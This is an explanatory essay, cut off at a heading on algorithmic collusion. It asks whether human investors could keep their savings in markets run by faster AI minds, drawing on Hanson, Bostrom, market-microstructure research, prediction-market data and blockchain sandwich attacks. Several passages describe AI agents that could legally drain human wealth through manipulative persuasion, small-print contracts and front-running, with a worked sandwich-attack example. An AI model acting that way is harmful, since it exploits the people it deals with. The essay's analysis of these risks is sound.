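# Could Human Investors Keep Their Savings in Markets Run by Faster Minds?

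## What is the worry, and who has raised it?

If machines come to do nearly all paid work, most people will have to live on what they own. A fifty-year-old bookkeeper, for example, might lose her job to software and be unable to find another because software does those jobs too. Suppose she has $400,000, mostly in shares and the rest in bonds, and pays for rent and food with the income, selling a few shares when she runs short. The courts still uphold her ownership of all of it, and no one robs her. But the traders who buy her shares, the managers of the companies she part-owns and the designers of the savings plans offered to her are now minds that think at least as well as she does and a thousand times faster. The worry is that her money could still pass to them bit by bit, through trades and contracts she agrees to and decisions that company law allows.

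Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued for years about how human investors would fare alongside faster minds. They have mostly debated whether those minds would respect human property at all, and have given much less attention to whether investors could keep their savings while everyone obeys the law.

### What the bookkeeper owns, and how she sells it

A share is a fraction of a company. If a company has issued a million shares and the bookkeeper holds ten, she owns one hundred-thousandth of it. She receives that fraction of whatever profit the directors decide to pay out, and she has ten votes when the owners elect those directors. Nobody promises her a payment, and she has no say in the daily business.

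A bond is a loan that investors can sell to one another. The borrower, a company or a government, must pay fixed interest and repay the loan on a set date. Bondholders are paid before shareholders if a company fails, but they gain nothing extra if it prospers.

The market price of a share is roughly what the next buyer will pay for it. It moves as buyers and sellers learn things that affect the company's future profits, so it reflects much of what they know. This helps ordinary savers today. The bookkeeper can sell at the market price and benefit from other people's research without doing any.

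Her buyer will often be a market maker, a firm that is always ready to buy or sell the same share. It might offer to buy at $99.95 and sell at $100.05. The ten-cent difference, called the spread, pays the firm for being available and for the risk that the other trader knows something it doesn't.

An index fund holds every asset on a published list in fixed proportions, usually by market value. If one company makes up 3 percent of the list's value, the fund keeps 3 percent of its money in that company's shares. The manager doesn't need to judge which companies are good, so the fund charges low fees, and savers who hold it seldom have to trade.

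### A thousand times human speed

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has worked out the most detailed picture of an economy run by faster minds, which are brain emulations he calls "ems". To make one, technicians would scan a human brain, record its cells and their connections, and build a computer model that responds to inputs as the brain would. The model could then do that person's job, and its owners could copy it as often as they liked. In the *Introduction* to The Age of Em (2016), Hanson summarizes what he thinks would follow. Billions and perhaps trillions of ems, most of them copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the work, fill a few dense cities. Their wages barely cover the cost of running them. The typical em thinks about 1,000 times faster than a human, and the economy doubles roughly every month. Humans live far from the cities, mostly in comfortable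 retirement on their investments.

A factor of 1,000 is hard to grasp, so it helps to convert some familiar stretches of time.

| By the human clock | As the typical em experiences it |
|---|---|
| One second | 17 minutes |
| One minute | 17 hours |
| One hour | 6 weeks |
| A night's sleep (8 hours) | 11 months |
| One day | 2.7 years |
| One month | 82 years |
| One year | 1,000 years |

If the bookkeeper takes a weekend to think over an offer, the em who made it has five and a half years to prepare for her answer. A company that reports to its owners every three months, as large American companies now do, would report once in 250 years of its managers' experience. In his book's chapter on humans, Hanson concludes that humans would adapt very little during the whole period, since only days pass for them while ems live through years. Most changes in their lives would come from outside, through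 shifts in interest rates, rents and other prices, and through many new products.

Humans and ems would also experience this growth differently. Twelve doublings in a year would multiply the economy by about 4,000. For the ems, each doubling would take most of a lifetime, so the economy would grow less than 1 percent per subjective year, slower than the human economy grows today. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson rounded the doubling time to a subjective century and said that an em's mind would by then have grown too inflexible to compete with younger ones. If the bookkeeper had bought a bond beforehand at 5 percent interest, it would be worth almost nothing relative to the economy within a year. Her shares could keep up if they were in the parts of the economy that grow.

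Bryan Caplan, an economist in Hanson's department, rejected the monthly doubling in a critique of the book on Econlib (2016). One reader objected that an em needs only hardware, electricity and a connected building, and that these could plausibly double in a month. The dispute matters less here because slower growth would shrink the bookkeeper's cushion against losses but would not change the difference in speed between her and the other side.

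The worry doesn't depend much on emulations either. Hanson expected them to arrive first because he thought other AI systems that could do almost all jobs were two to four centuries away, and progress since then has been faster than he forecast. But *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016) points out that the economics is much the same with robots of any kind. Once robots do the work, the economy might double monthly, and humans have to get their income from assets such as stock, patents and real estate.

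### Speed, knowledge and numbers

People who call these minds "smarter" often run together three separate advantages, and the bookkeeper is exposed to each in a different way.

Suppose a drug company publishes bad trial results at noon, and the bookkeeper sees the headline one minute later. By then a faster mind has had the equivalent of 17 hours to study the results and sell its shares. Its advantage is speed, since both sides can read the same information. That advantage fades if the bookkeeper doesn't need to trade that day, because the price will reflect the news long before she next sells anything.

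A mind could also have an advantage because it knows more, even if it thinks no faster than a human. If it understood the chemistry well enough to expect the failure, it could have sold a week earlier. Waiting is a poor defense against such a seller, because the bookkeeper cannot tell whether the seller still knows something she doesn't. One side has the same advantage whenever it understands a contract better than the other, no matter how long both have had to read it.

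Minds that run on computers are easy to copy, so a firm could use a great many of them. Hanson describes ems who split off copies for a task of a few hours, after which the copy ends or retires. Today no bank could afford to give a customer with $400,000 the full-time attention of a brilliant salesman. With cheap copies, a firm could assign one to every human saver to study how she spends, what she reads and which arguments have persuaded her before. Copying can also help the saver. Competition among many sellers may lower prices, and she could hire a copy to advise her if she could tell whose interests it served.

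Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, so a firm could use the same budget to run one mind at 1,000 times human speed or a thousand minds at human speed, whichever suited the job. It could not buy greater knowledge as directly. Hanson's ems are very able, but almost all of them stay near the range of human variation, so his scenario is mainly about speed and numbers. AI systems that understand finance, law or persuasion better than any human would also have an advantage in knowledge, which his scenario mostly leaves out. This is a reason for some caution in applying his conclusions to them.

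### Comfortable retirees or poor rentiers

Of the main writers, Hanson is the most hopeful about human savers. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a blog post from 2009, he compared life among far abler robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so he looks for low prices and people law-abiding enough to respect property, and their other values hardly matter to him. In his book, he adds that the retirees could expect to start out rich, because humans own everything from which the em economy would grow. He said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that humans would be rich as a group and "get richer fast".

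In *Human Legacies*, Hanson expects asset values to double about as fast as the economy, but warns that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. TED published an excerpt from the book in which he advises readers to build up a varied portfolio of stocks, real estate and intellectual property well before wages disappear. When Caplan attacked the case for human retirees as weak, Hanson replied, in a passage Caplan quoted on Econlib, that Caplan had read more reassurance into it than he could offer. Even if humans came safely through the year or two of the em era, Hanson could say little about what would come after.

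In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson goes through the reasons someone might fear robots with unfamiliar values. One is an inherited fear of strangers, which he thinks is a poor guide. Another is that richer rivals may outbid us for scarce things such as houses with a sea view. The last is war and theft. He argues that if property rights are secure, modest savings today could support many descendants. He does not discuss the risk of losing those savings in a long series of bad bargains with cleverer parties. His argument depends on this risk being small, because savings support descendants only if the owner receives something close to the market return. Even with secure property rights, an owner can sell an asset too cheaply or pay away most of its income in fees.

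The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), is gloomier, though for another reason. He first considers a world with cheap substitutes for human workers, little regulation and strong property rights. *Superintelligence 17*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, summarizes his argument that wages would fall to about the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a human needs to live, and capital would earn all the income. Humans who own capital would become very wealthy. But population may then grow until resources are scarce, and copyable minds can multiply far faster than humans. In that later state, Bostrom writes, most humans might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". A rentier lives on income from property, as the bookkeeper does. Bostrom's rentiers are poor mainly because so many humans and other minds share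 the available resources, and clever dealing by others plays little part.

The host of the same reading group raises the possibility of clever dealing in *Superintelligence 18*, writing that biological humans would do quite well so long as they hold some investments, do not multiply too much, and do not have too much of their property stolen or artfully maneuvered away from them. "Artfully maneuvered" covers most of what could happen to the bookkeeper. The host judges these risks not to be very large but gives no argument for that judgment.

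*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* raises a different worry, that existing owners would become a permanent ruling caste after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever human minds can. This could happen only if the owners kept their wealth, so anyone who has this worry already assumes that human investors could keep their savings.

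Critics in online essays and discussion threads answer no, or at least give a warning. One of their arguments is that landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling most governments, yet within two centuries they had become minor players, in several countries without any violence. These critics expect humans to decline in the same way, because new industries are hard to buy into from outside, managers take power from distant owners, and wealth that leaks to AI systems then compounds. Others reply that the heirs of the old nobility are still, on average, very rich. Both claims can be true, because a family can keep or increase the amount it owns while its fraction of all wealth shrinks to almost nothing. The human share is this fraction for all humans together. Whether the bookkeeper can pay her rent depends mostly on the amount she owns, although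 a small share could hurt her too if richer bidders drove up the price of land.

Another critic accepts that the value of capital will probably rise sharply, but worries that owners will no longer be able to tell true records from forged ones, and so will be unable to check what they own or what others owe them.

The most sweeping claim comes from a commenter who argues that agents much smarter than today's firms, driven by market incentives and with no goodwill toward humans, could take everything from unmodified humans without breaking the accepted rules. They would use methods that companies already use, such as manipulative advertising, small-print contracts, and lobbying to rewrite the law. The commenter later narrowed the claim from "all" humans to "most". One answer from the other side is that a society could ban overwhelming persuasion as a kind of theft, as it would ban mind control.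 The commenter doubted that any such ban would be complete, and expected even slightly superhuman salesmanship to reduce the human share over time.

Neither side estimates how fast humans would lose money. The critics list real ways it could happen and conclude that humans would lose nearly everything. The optimists assume that the losses would stay small. But better-informed traders could use the same methods to take a thousandth of a saver's wealth each year or a tenth, and those rates would leave her in very different positions.

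### The assumption that property law holds

All of this assumes that courts will keep enforcing human ownership and human contracts on the same terms as everyone else's. The assumption leaves open the detailed rules on disclosure, fraud and unfair terms, which legislators could tighten or relax. Some writers reject it, including Simon Lermen, whose *On Owning Galaxies* describes property rights as even more fragile than human survival.

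Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, makes the fullest case that humans could keep their savings. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that AIs with wages and property would have a lot to lose if the property system broke down. In a 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he added that any AI may become obsolete, and so has reason to fear a precedent for taking property from those who are no longer useful. The host, Daniel Filan, doubted that this would protect humans, since the AIs could take property only from those who produce nothing and spare those who still produce something.

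## Why does trading with a faster or better-informed party lose money?

The courts can uphold the bookkeeper's ownership of every share, but they don't control the price she gets when she sells one. A buyer who knows more than she does will mostly buy when the share is worth more than she is charging. Economists use the term adverse selection for the loss that comes from dealing with people who trade with you mainly when they know the price favors them.

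An investor can lose money to better-informed traders even if nobody targets her. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that she loses it through the bid-ask spread, even if she only ever trades with an honest market maker that earns no profit.

### How informed traders widen the spread

Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $90 or $110. A fraction m of traders know which. The rest don't know and trade for reasons of their own, half of them buying and half selling. The market maker doesn't know the value either and can't tell which traders do.

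If the firm sold at $100, the average value, it would lose money, because informed customers would buy only when the share was worth $110. It has to work out what the share is worth on average given that someone wants to buy it. When the value is $110, all the informed customers and half of the others buy, so the chance that the next customer is a buyer is m + (1 − m)/2, which equals (1 + m)/2. When the value is $90, only the uninformed buy, and the chance is (1 − m)/2. Both values were equally likely beforehand, so once a buyer appears, the chance that the share is worth $110 is (1 + m)/2. Its expected value is then

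90 + 20 × (1 + m)/2 = 100 + 10m.

This is the lowest price at which the firm can sell without expecting a loss, and competition from other market makers stops it from charging more. By the same reasoning, the firm buys at 100 − 10m. An uninformed trader therefore loses 10m dollars on every trade, whether she buys or sells.

| Fraction informed (m) | Market maker sells at | Market maker buys at | Uninformed trader loses | Informed trader gains |
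|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $101 | $99 | $1 | $9 |
| 0.5 | $105 | $95 | $5 | $5 |
| 0.9 | $109 | $91 | $9 | $1 |

The firm passes everything the uninformed customers lose to the informed ones. If m, the informed share of customers, is 0.1, then out of a hundred customers, ninety uninformed ones lose $1 each and ten informed ones gain $9 each. If m is 0.9, the total loss is still $90, but it is split among only ten uninformed customers, who lose $9 each.

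If the bookkeeper sells $20,000 of such shares in a year, she loses $200 when m is 0.1 and $1,800 when it is 0.9. That is 0.05 percent or 0.45 percent of her $400,000. Someone who sold all their shares and bought them back each month would make 24 trades a year and lose about a fifth of their money, even when m is 0.1. The losses also depend on how much the informed traders know. If the share could be worth only $99 or $101, every loss in the table would be a tenth as large.

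Glosten and Milgrom call their informed traders insiders, but say these may be people who are especially skillful at processing public information. Faster minds would therefore qualify even without a private source of information. Since m includes only traders who know more than the market maker, it would not necessarily approach 1 if faster minds did most of the trading. If the market maker knows everything its customers know, the adverse selection disappears and competition brings both of its prices to the share's expected value. The bookkeeper could then get a fair price from a firm that understood the share far better than she did, as long as equally skilled firms competed for her business.

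The spread also changes with each trade, because each trade reveals information. Take m = 0.5 and suppose the first customer buys at $105. The firm now puts the chance of $110 at three in four, and its next prices are $108 and $100, so the spread narrows from $10 to $8. Glosten and Milgrom find that when informed traders are few, doubling their fraction roughly doubles the spread for any given beliefs about the asset's value, but cuts the time the market needs to absorb their knowledge to about a quarter. Over a long enough period, the average spread can therefore be smaller with more informed traders. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) likewise says that the simple rule that more informed traders widen the spread needs modification when the spread is followed over time.

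The danger is greater if savers can refuse to trade. The bookkeeper has to pay her rent, but many others will decline a bad price. Each one who leaves raises the fraction of informed traders among those who remain, so the market maker has to widen the spread again. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, when the informed fraction is 0.3, there can be no price at which the market maker can sell without a loss, so it stops selling. With other numbers it stops buying too, and someone in the bookkeeper's position could not sell her shares until the news became public some other way.

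### Why anyone trades

If trading with informed people loses money, the uninformed should refuse, leaving the informed to trade with one another. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved that under certain conditions they wouldn't do that either. Suppose all traders dislike risk, agree on how to interpret evidence, and have already traded until no further exchange could help one without hurting another. Some of them then receive private information. If it is common knowledge that everyone finds a proposed trade acceptable (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), then no one can expect to gain from the trade. The only remaining reason to trade is to win a bet, and the other side's willingness to bet is evidence that they have information favoring their side.

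Milgrom and Stokey illustrate this with an even bet of one dollar between Ann and Bob. Each person's chance of winning depends on a number from 1 to 5. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, and Bob knows that it is 2 or 3. On that information alone, each has a two-in-three chance of winning and should accept. But Ann can rule out 4 if Bob accepts. At 4, Bob would know only that the number was 4 or 5. He would expect her to refuse at 5, where she would know the odds were against her, so he would infer from her acceptance that the number was 4. He would then refuse, because at 4 she wins three times in four. If he accepts, the number must therefore be 3, where each of them has an even chance. Anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline such a bet. The economist Milton Harris named this result after Groucho Marx, who didn't want to join any club that would have him as a member.

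People trade a lot, so some of the no-trade theorem's conditions must fail. The bookkeeper trades because she needs cash. She would rather have $99 today than a share worth $100 that she cannot spend, and the buyer would rather have the share, so both can gain. Glosten and Milgrom's model includes people like her, who trade because of their stage of life, a promotion, unemployment, disability or a death. They note that without such people, the theorem implies a spread so wide that nobody would trade.

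Other people trade because, like Ann and Bob at first, they have a clue and don't ask why the other side agrees to the trade. They can lose more than the bookkeeper, because her spending limits how much she must sell and nothing comparable limits someone who trades on opinions. A saver who stays out can still learn from prices. In the market that Milgrom and Stokey describe, each trader learns more from a change in prices than from her own private information, and anyone can look at a price without trading.

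### What an unattended order costs

The slower side loses money even when both sides read the same news. Suppose the bookkeeper posts an order to sell a share at $100 and goes out for the afternoon. Until she withdraws it, everyone else has the right, but not the duty, to buy at $100. Traders call such a right an option, and they normally pay for one. *Information Effects on the Bid‐Ask Spread* (Copeland and Galai, 1983) describes a market maker's standing prices as two options that it grants to informed traders, one to buy from it and one to sell to it. On this account, spreads should be wider for shares whose prices move more, and narrower where there is more competition and activity.

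A short calculation gives the value of her gift. Let s be the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the price change over one unit of time. If successive changes are independent, their variances add up, so the standard deviation over a time t is s√t. Suppose also that the changes follow a bell curve centered on zero. If the price falls, nobody takes her order and it has cost her nothing. If the price rises, the order becomes stale, someone buys at the old price and she loses the difference. The average over all outcomes is

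expected loss = s√(t/2π), or about 0.4 × s√t.

If news arrives k times faster, one human day contains k days' worth of it. Volatility per human day then rises from s to s√k, again because variances add. With k at 1,000, a volatility of 1 percent a day becomes about 32 percent. The table applies both figures to a $10,000 order in a market that never closes.

| Time unattended | Expected loss at 1% a day | Expected loss if news arrives 1,000 times faster |
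|---|---|---|
| One minute | $1 (0.01%) | $33 (0.33%) |
| One day | $40 (0.4%) | about $1,300 (13%) |
| One week | $106 (1.1%) | about $3,300 (33%) |

News need not speed up as much as thought does. Hanson's em economy doubles every month, while today's economy takes perhaps 15 to 20 years to double, so 200 might be a better guess for k. Volatility would then rise about 14 times, and an order left open for a day would lose between 5 and 6 percent.

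The formula also assumes that a fast trader can wait until the end of the period to decide whether to take the order, or that the news comes all at once. Competition usually rules out waiting. If many traders are watching, one will buy as soon as the market price is a cent above the bookkeeper's price, and she will lose only a cent. Large losses require a sudden jump in the price, or a market so quiet that only one fast trader is paying attention.

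She can avoid most of this by accepting the best price on offer when she sells. If she then takes a day to decide, she loses nothing on average, because the price is as likely to rise as to fall in the meantime. She still pays the spread, which includes what the market maker expects to lose on its own stale orders.

### Speed races in London

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured what those stale orders cost in a real market. Exchange records normally leave out failed attempts, so a researcher can see who took a stale order but not who tried too late. The researchers made a formal legal request to the London Stock Exchange for all messages between traders and the exchange, including failed attempts, for about 350 large British companies over nine weeks in 2015. A race appeared in these records as a cluster of attempts to take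 or cancel the same order, some of which failed.

The study found an average of 537 races a day in the shares of each of the hundred largest companies, or about one a minute. The winner's most common lead over the first loser was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume, and six firms won 82 percent of them. The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later.

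Firms in these races don't need private information. When the price of an American stock index moves in Chicago, every fast firm sees it at almost the same moment and knows that related prices in London are out of date. Exchanges handle requests one at a time, so the firm whose request arrives first makes the profit. Budish and other economists have proposed holding auctions at short, regular intervals to remove the reward for arriving first.

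Firms that post orders recover their losses by charging everyone a wider spread. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at about half a basis point, or 0.005 percent of the value traded, which is roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. On the bookkeeper's $20,000 of sales, it is one dollar. The effective spread in their data averaged just over 3 basis points, or about $6 on the same sales. They estimate that ending the races would lower investors' trading costs by 17 percent. They also report that trading became much cheaper overall when computers replaced people on trading floors, and that most of the savings came in the early years of the change.

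A human needs about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin in London. On simple signals, machines already have a larger speed advantage than the thousandfold one in Hanson's scenario, and it costs ordinary investors very little. This is the best evidence that a speed gap alone need not ruin anyone. But the evidence covers only news that a program can act on mechanically, such as a price that has moved in another city. Even the fastest firms may need minutes or hours to judge what a court ruling or a set of company accounts means. Faster minds could also race to trade on that kind of news, which moves prices by far more than £2 a trade.

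### Who loses today

The most complete evidence on ordinary investors comes from *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009), which covers the trades of every investor in Taiwan's market. Trading lowered individuals' combined return by 3.8 percentage points a year, and their losses equaled 2.2 percent of the country's annual output. Institutions, such as investment funds and insurers, gained 1.5 points a year.

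About two-thirds of the 3.8 points went to commissions and a transaction tax, which leaves a little over one point a year lost to cleverer traders through poor trades and poor timing. Taiwanese individuals also traded unusually often in the late 1990s, the period the study covers. The bookkeeper, who sells a twentieth of her holdings in a year, would have lost much less. But the institutions that gained were run by human professionals, so faster minds could take more from people who trade as much as the Taiwanese did.

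Barber and colleagues traced virtually all of the individuals' trading losses to aggressive orders, which accept a price already on offer. In the earlier calculation the standing order loses, but recent work on prediction markets shows how both can be true. In these markets people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60 percent. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues examined 588 million trades on Polymarket, the largest such market. The winners mostly posted standing orders, and the losers mostly accepted them.

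FlowingData's *More people losing money in prediction markets* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post analysis, reports that many of the big winners appeared to be professionals placing thousands or even millions of automated bets. A program can withdraw an order the moment news arrives, so it collects the spread and seldom gives others the option to trade at an outdated price. The ordinary bettor on the other side chooses to trade on a hunch and pays the spread to do it. According to a news analysis of Polymarket's records carried by The Edge Singapore, automated traders now largely fill the role of the bookmaker, although the site presents itself as a place where people bet against one another. Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* notes that traditional bookmakers often limit or ban customers who keep winning, while Polymarket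 lets them stay.

Profits on Polymarket are very concentrated. Akey and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of profitable users took 76.5 percent of all profits. In *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), an interview with Investments & Wealth Review, three members of the team said that about 40 percent of users were ahead, but the top 0.1 percent of traders had roughly half of all the gains.

According to the analysis in The Edge Singapore, a small proportion of Polymarket's accounts also made up most of the trading volume. Many of the big winners placed thousands of bets, so trading more often increases losses only for people without an advantage.

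*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a working paper that sorted Polymarket accounts by whether chance could explain their results. About 3 percent were skilled winners, 29 percent were lucky winners, 61 percent were unlucky losers, and 6 percent lost too consistently for bad luck to explain. In a repeat of the test on other events, 44 percent of the skilled accounts kept that label, compared with about 10 percent of skilled managers in studies of investment funds. Speed was only one of the advantages of the skilled group, which includes weather modelers, sports specialists and accounts whose profits look like the result of inside information.

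The "unlucky" group may be large partly because most people bet so little. Pew Research Center followed 11,989 Polymarket accounts for six weeks in May and June 2026. The median user made 46 trades, and the average trade was worth $6.50. With so few bets, a statistical test can rarely distinguish bad judgment from bad luck.

Prediction markets are harsher than owning shares, because every dollar won is a dollar another user lost, whereas a shareholder receives part of a company's profits whether or not she trades. Prediction market prices can also be useful to people who never bet. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that prices on Kalshi, a rival to Polymarket, were more accurate than every poll-based model in the national, state and Senate races. They were worse in small markets on single House districts, where little money was at stake,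 so traders had less reason to correct a wrong price.

### Robot traders, then and now

Trading programs outperformed people in controlled experiments long before programs could read the news. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (Snashall and Cliff, 2019) describes an IBM study, presented in 2001, in which people and simple trading programs traded in the same laboratory market. Two of the programs consistently did better than the people.

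Markets of this kind follow a design by the economist Vernon Smith. The experimenter assigns participants to be buyers or sellers and gives them artificial money or goods to trade. Both sides of a deal can gain, and the humans lost only in the sense that they took a smaller share of the gain. The programs had no inside knowledge of what anything was worth, but they were better at choosing which price to offer and when. The bookkeeper faces the same disadvantage whenever she haggles over a price, even if the other side knows no more than she does.

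A later program called Adaptive-Aggressive was considered the best published trader for more than a decade. Snashall and Cliff ran more than a million simulated market sessions and found that an IBM program from 2002 routinely beat it. Earlier tests had shown that the winner depends on which other programs are in the market. A strategy that does well against humans may therefore do badly once most of its opponents are machines, and faster minds would have to devote much of their effort to competing with one another.

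Programs now do much of the trading that humans used to do, but most of them follow narrow rules. Agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are newer. *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in late November that professional traders expected to keep their jobs for a while, because agents might go rogue and clients value human relationships. These traders have an obvious interest in believing this, and neither of their reasons is that the agents trade badly.

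*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested how such agents trade in simulated markets, using fourteen leading language models. Most markets consisted of twenty copies of the same model. Each agent began with 100 units of cash and four shares, and was told to earn as much as it could over twenty rounds. Cash earned 5 percent a round and a share paid 0.7 units on average, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05, or 14 units, throughout. The agents had all the figures they needed to work this out, but they still sold too early when shares had risen and held on to shares that had fallen, as human investors do. They expected recent price changes to continue, and their trading produced bubbles. Unlike people, whose trades often have little to do with their stated forecasts, the agents acted on theirs.

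Ouyang and Sui suggest that the models picked up these habits from human writing. If so, more capable models might keep some of them, and a trader with human biases is less dangerous to the bookkeeper than the perfectly informed trader in Glosten and Milgrom's model. But she shouldn't count on these biases lasting. Developers have released stronger models since the April 2026 experiment, and Ouyang and Sui could already shrink the bubbles by adding instructions that warned the agents against particular biases, as a firm with money at stake would.

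In *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency*, Barucca and Morone (2025) expect cheap AI to remove predictable errors from prices as more traders use it. In a fully efficient market, they argue, an uninformed person can hold a share of everything and ignore trading strategies. While errors remain, a slow human with limited information has almost no chance of outperforming traders who can find them. The errors can also hurt her. If she had to buy or sell during one of the bubbles in Ouyang and Sui's markets, she could get a price far from 14 units, even though none of the traders there knew more than she did.

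## Could faster minds move prices against human savers?

A trader can profit from knowing that a price is wrong, or from making it wrong. Economists call the second manipulation, and it affects other people differently from adverse selection. When someone who knows that a share is worth $110 buys it at $100, the purchase moves the price closer to $110, which helps whoever trades next. A manipulator moves the price away from the share's value, and then needs somebody to trade at the wrong price before it recovers.

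Allen and Gale (1992), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, distinguish three ways to manipulate a share price. In manipulation by action, someone changes the company's actual value. For example, a manager could sell the company's shares short (borrow and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less) and then close a profitable factory. In manipulation by information, someone spreads a false report about the company. Allen and Gale note that America's Securities Exchange Act of 1934 outlawed short selling by a company's own managers and the release of false information. In manipulation by trading alone, an uninformed trader tries to move the price only by buying and selling.

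### Profiting from trades alone

The third method is hard because the manipulator has to undo its trades. Suppose it buys ten blocks of a share that starts at $100, and each purchase raises the price by 10 cents. The price reaches $101, and the manipulator has paid about $100.50 on average. If each sale then lowers the price by 10 cents, it also sells at about $100.50 on average, so it makes no profit on the trades and loses what it paid in fees.

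Allen and Gale show that a profit is still possible if other investors think the manipulator might be informed. Those investors raise their estimate of the share's value when they see a large purchase, and an informed buyer would also sell at some point, so the sale doesn't expose the bluff. Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, give another reason manipulation can be profitable. People who need cash often have to sell at once, but uninformed buyers can usually choose when to buy, and they cluster at times when they are less likely to meet an informed trader. At other times, a purchase is therefore more likely than a sale to come from an informed trader, so it moves the price further.

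If each sale in the example lowers the price by only 5 cents, the manipulator sells at about $100.75 on average and makes 25 cents a share. The opposite scheme, selling short first and buying back later, would lose 25 cents a share. So people like the bookkeeper, who must sell, make it easier to push prices up than down. She would gain if she happened to sell while a manipulator was pushing the price up. People who bought at the top, including younger savers, would lose.

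Faster minds could bluff well, since everyone would expect them to be well informed. But they would mostly trade with market makers and rivals that are just as fast, and these would learn how often a large purchase is a bluff. As bluffing became more common, prices would respond less to large purchases.

### Front-running on public blockchains

Manipulation is much easier for a trader who knows what another person is about to trade. If that person is about to buy, the trader can buy first, let the victim's purchase push the price up further, and then sell. This is called front-running, or a sandwich attack when the trader places one trade before the victim's and one after it.

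The best measurements come from blockchains, which are public records of who owns which digital tokens. On Ethereum, one of the largest, the computers that keep the record add trades in batches. A trade sent in the ordinary way is publicly visible before it is added, so a bot can see it and offer a higher fee to have its own trade go first.

Many token exchanges on blockchains use a program instead of a human market maker. The program holds a pool of two currencies and trades with anyone, often under a rule that the two amounts multiplied together must stay the same. Suppose a pool holds $100,000 and 1,000 tokens, and a buyer sends an order to spend $1,000. Ignoring fees, she should get 9.9 tokens, but a bot sees her order and acts before it goes through.

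| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 1,000 | A token costs about $100 |
| Bot spends $10,000 | 110,000 | 909.1 | Bot gets 90.9 tokens |
| Buyer spends $1,000 | 111,000 | 900.9 | Buyer gets 8.2 tokens |
| Bot sells its tokens | 100,826 | 991.8 | Bot gets $10,174 |

The bot makes $174, and the buyer gets 17 percent fewer tokens than she should have. She can limit the damage by setting her order to cancel if she would get, say, more than 1 percent fewer tokens than expected. The bot could then buy only about $500 worth of tokens ahead of her, and would make about $10.

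*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a real attack on May 10, 2025, that followed the same steps. A trader spent 0.83 ether, Ethereum's currency, on an obscure token called RATO. A bot had bought RATO just before him, so he received 157 million RATO instead of 167 million. The bot then sold, gaining about $128 before fees. Ethereum averaged more than 4,400 sandwich attacks a day between October 2022 and September 2024.

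*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder et al., 2019) made the first large measurement of such bots and found that they had taken at least $6 million. That figure covers only trades in which a bot bought and sold in a single step at a guaranteed profit, often because prices on two exchanges differed. In one case, someone had apparently mistyped an order and offered ten times the market price. Most of the $6 million is therefore more like profit from stale orders than profit from manipulation.

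Exchanges and software companies have since offered ways to keep pending trades out of public view, but these have helped less than users might expect. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) counted sandwich attacks on supposedly protected trades across six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026. They found 28 million on Solana, about 31,000 on Ethereum, 39,000 on Tron and 1,900 on Base. The attackers made more than $346 million after fees, nearly all of it on Solana, where the average attack earned about $12.

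The victims lose more than the attackers keep. For private trades on Ethereum in November and December 2024, *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) puts victims' losses at $409,237, an average of about $131 per attacked trade, and attackers' profits at $293,786.

Counts of this kind can be too high. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) examined newer networks with private queues and found that most apparent sandwiches between January and September 2025 made no money and were probably other kinds of automated trading. Heimbach and colleagues guard against this by counting only bots that made at least a hundred attacks, most of them profitable. They found no such bots on two of the six blockchains they studied, Arbitrum and Monad, although the protections there resemble those on Base and Solana. On Solana, attacks fell from a peak of about 125,000 a day to about 21,000 a day after October 2025.

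The bookkeeper's shares are safer than these tokens because a stockbroker who trades ahead of a customer's order is often breaking the law, and because the bookkeeper's sales are tiny beside the total trading in a large company's shares. If she sells $20,000 a year in equal monthly amounts, each sale is about $1,670 and hardly moves the price, so a bot has nothing to gain by trading ahead of her. She would have less protection with thinly traded assets, such as shares in small companies.

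More speed would add little to attacks that bots already carry out in seconds, but better prediction could add a lot. Some attackers on Base never saw the pending trades, but their victims traded so regularly that the bots could guess them. Faster minds could apply the same method to millions of retirees who all sell at the start of the month. Together these sales might be worth targeting, even though no single one would be, and so might the scheduled trades of large index funds.

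### Can trading algorithms collude without talking?

In the earlier examples, competition among traders helped keep the bookkeeper's losses small. That protection would weaken if faster minds stopped competing with one another.

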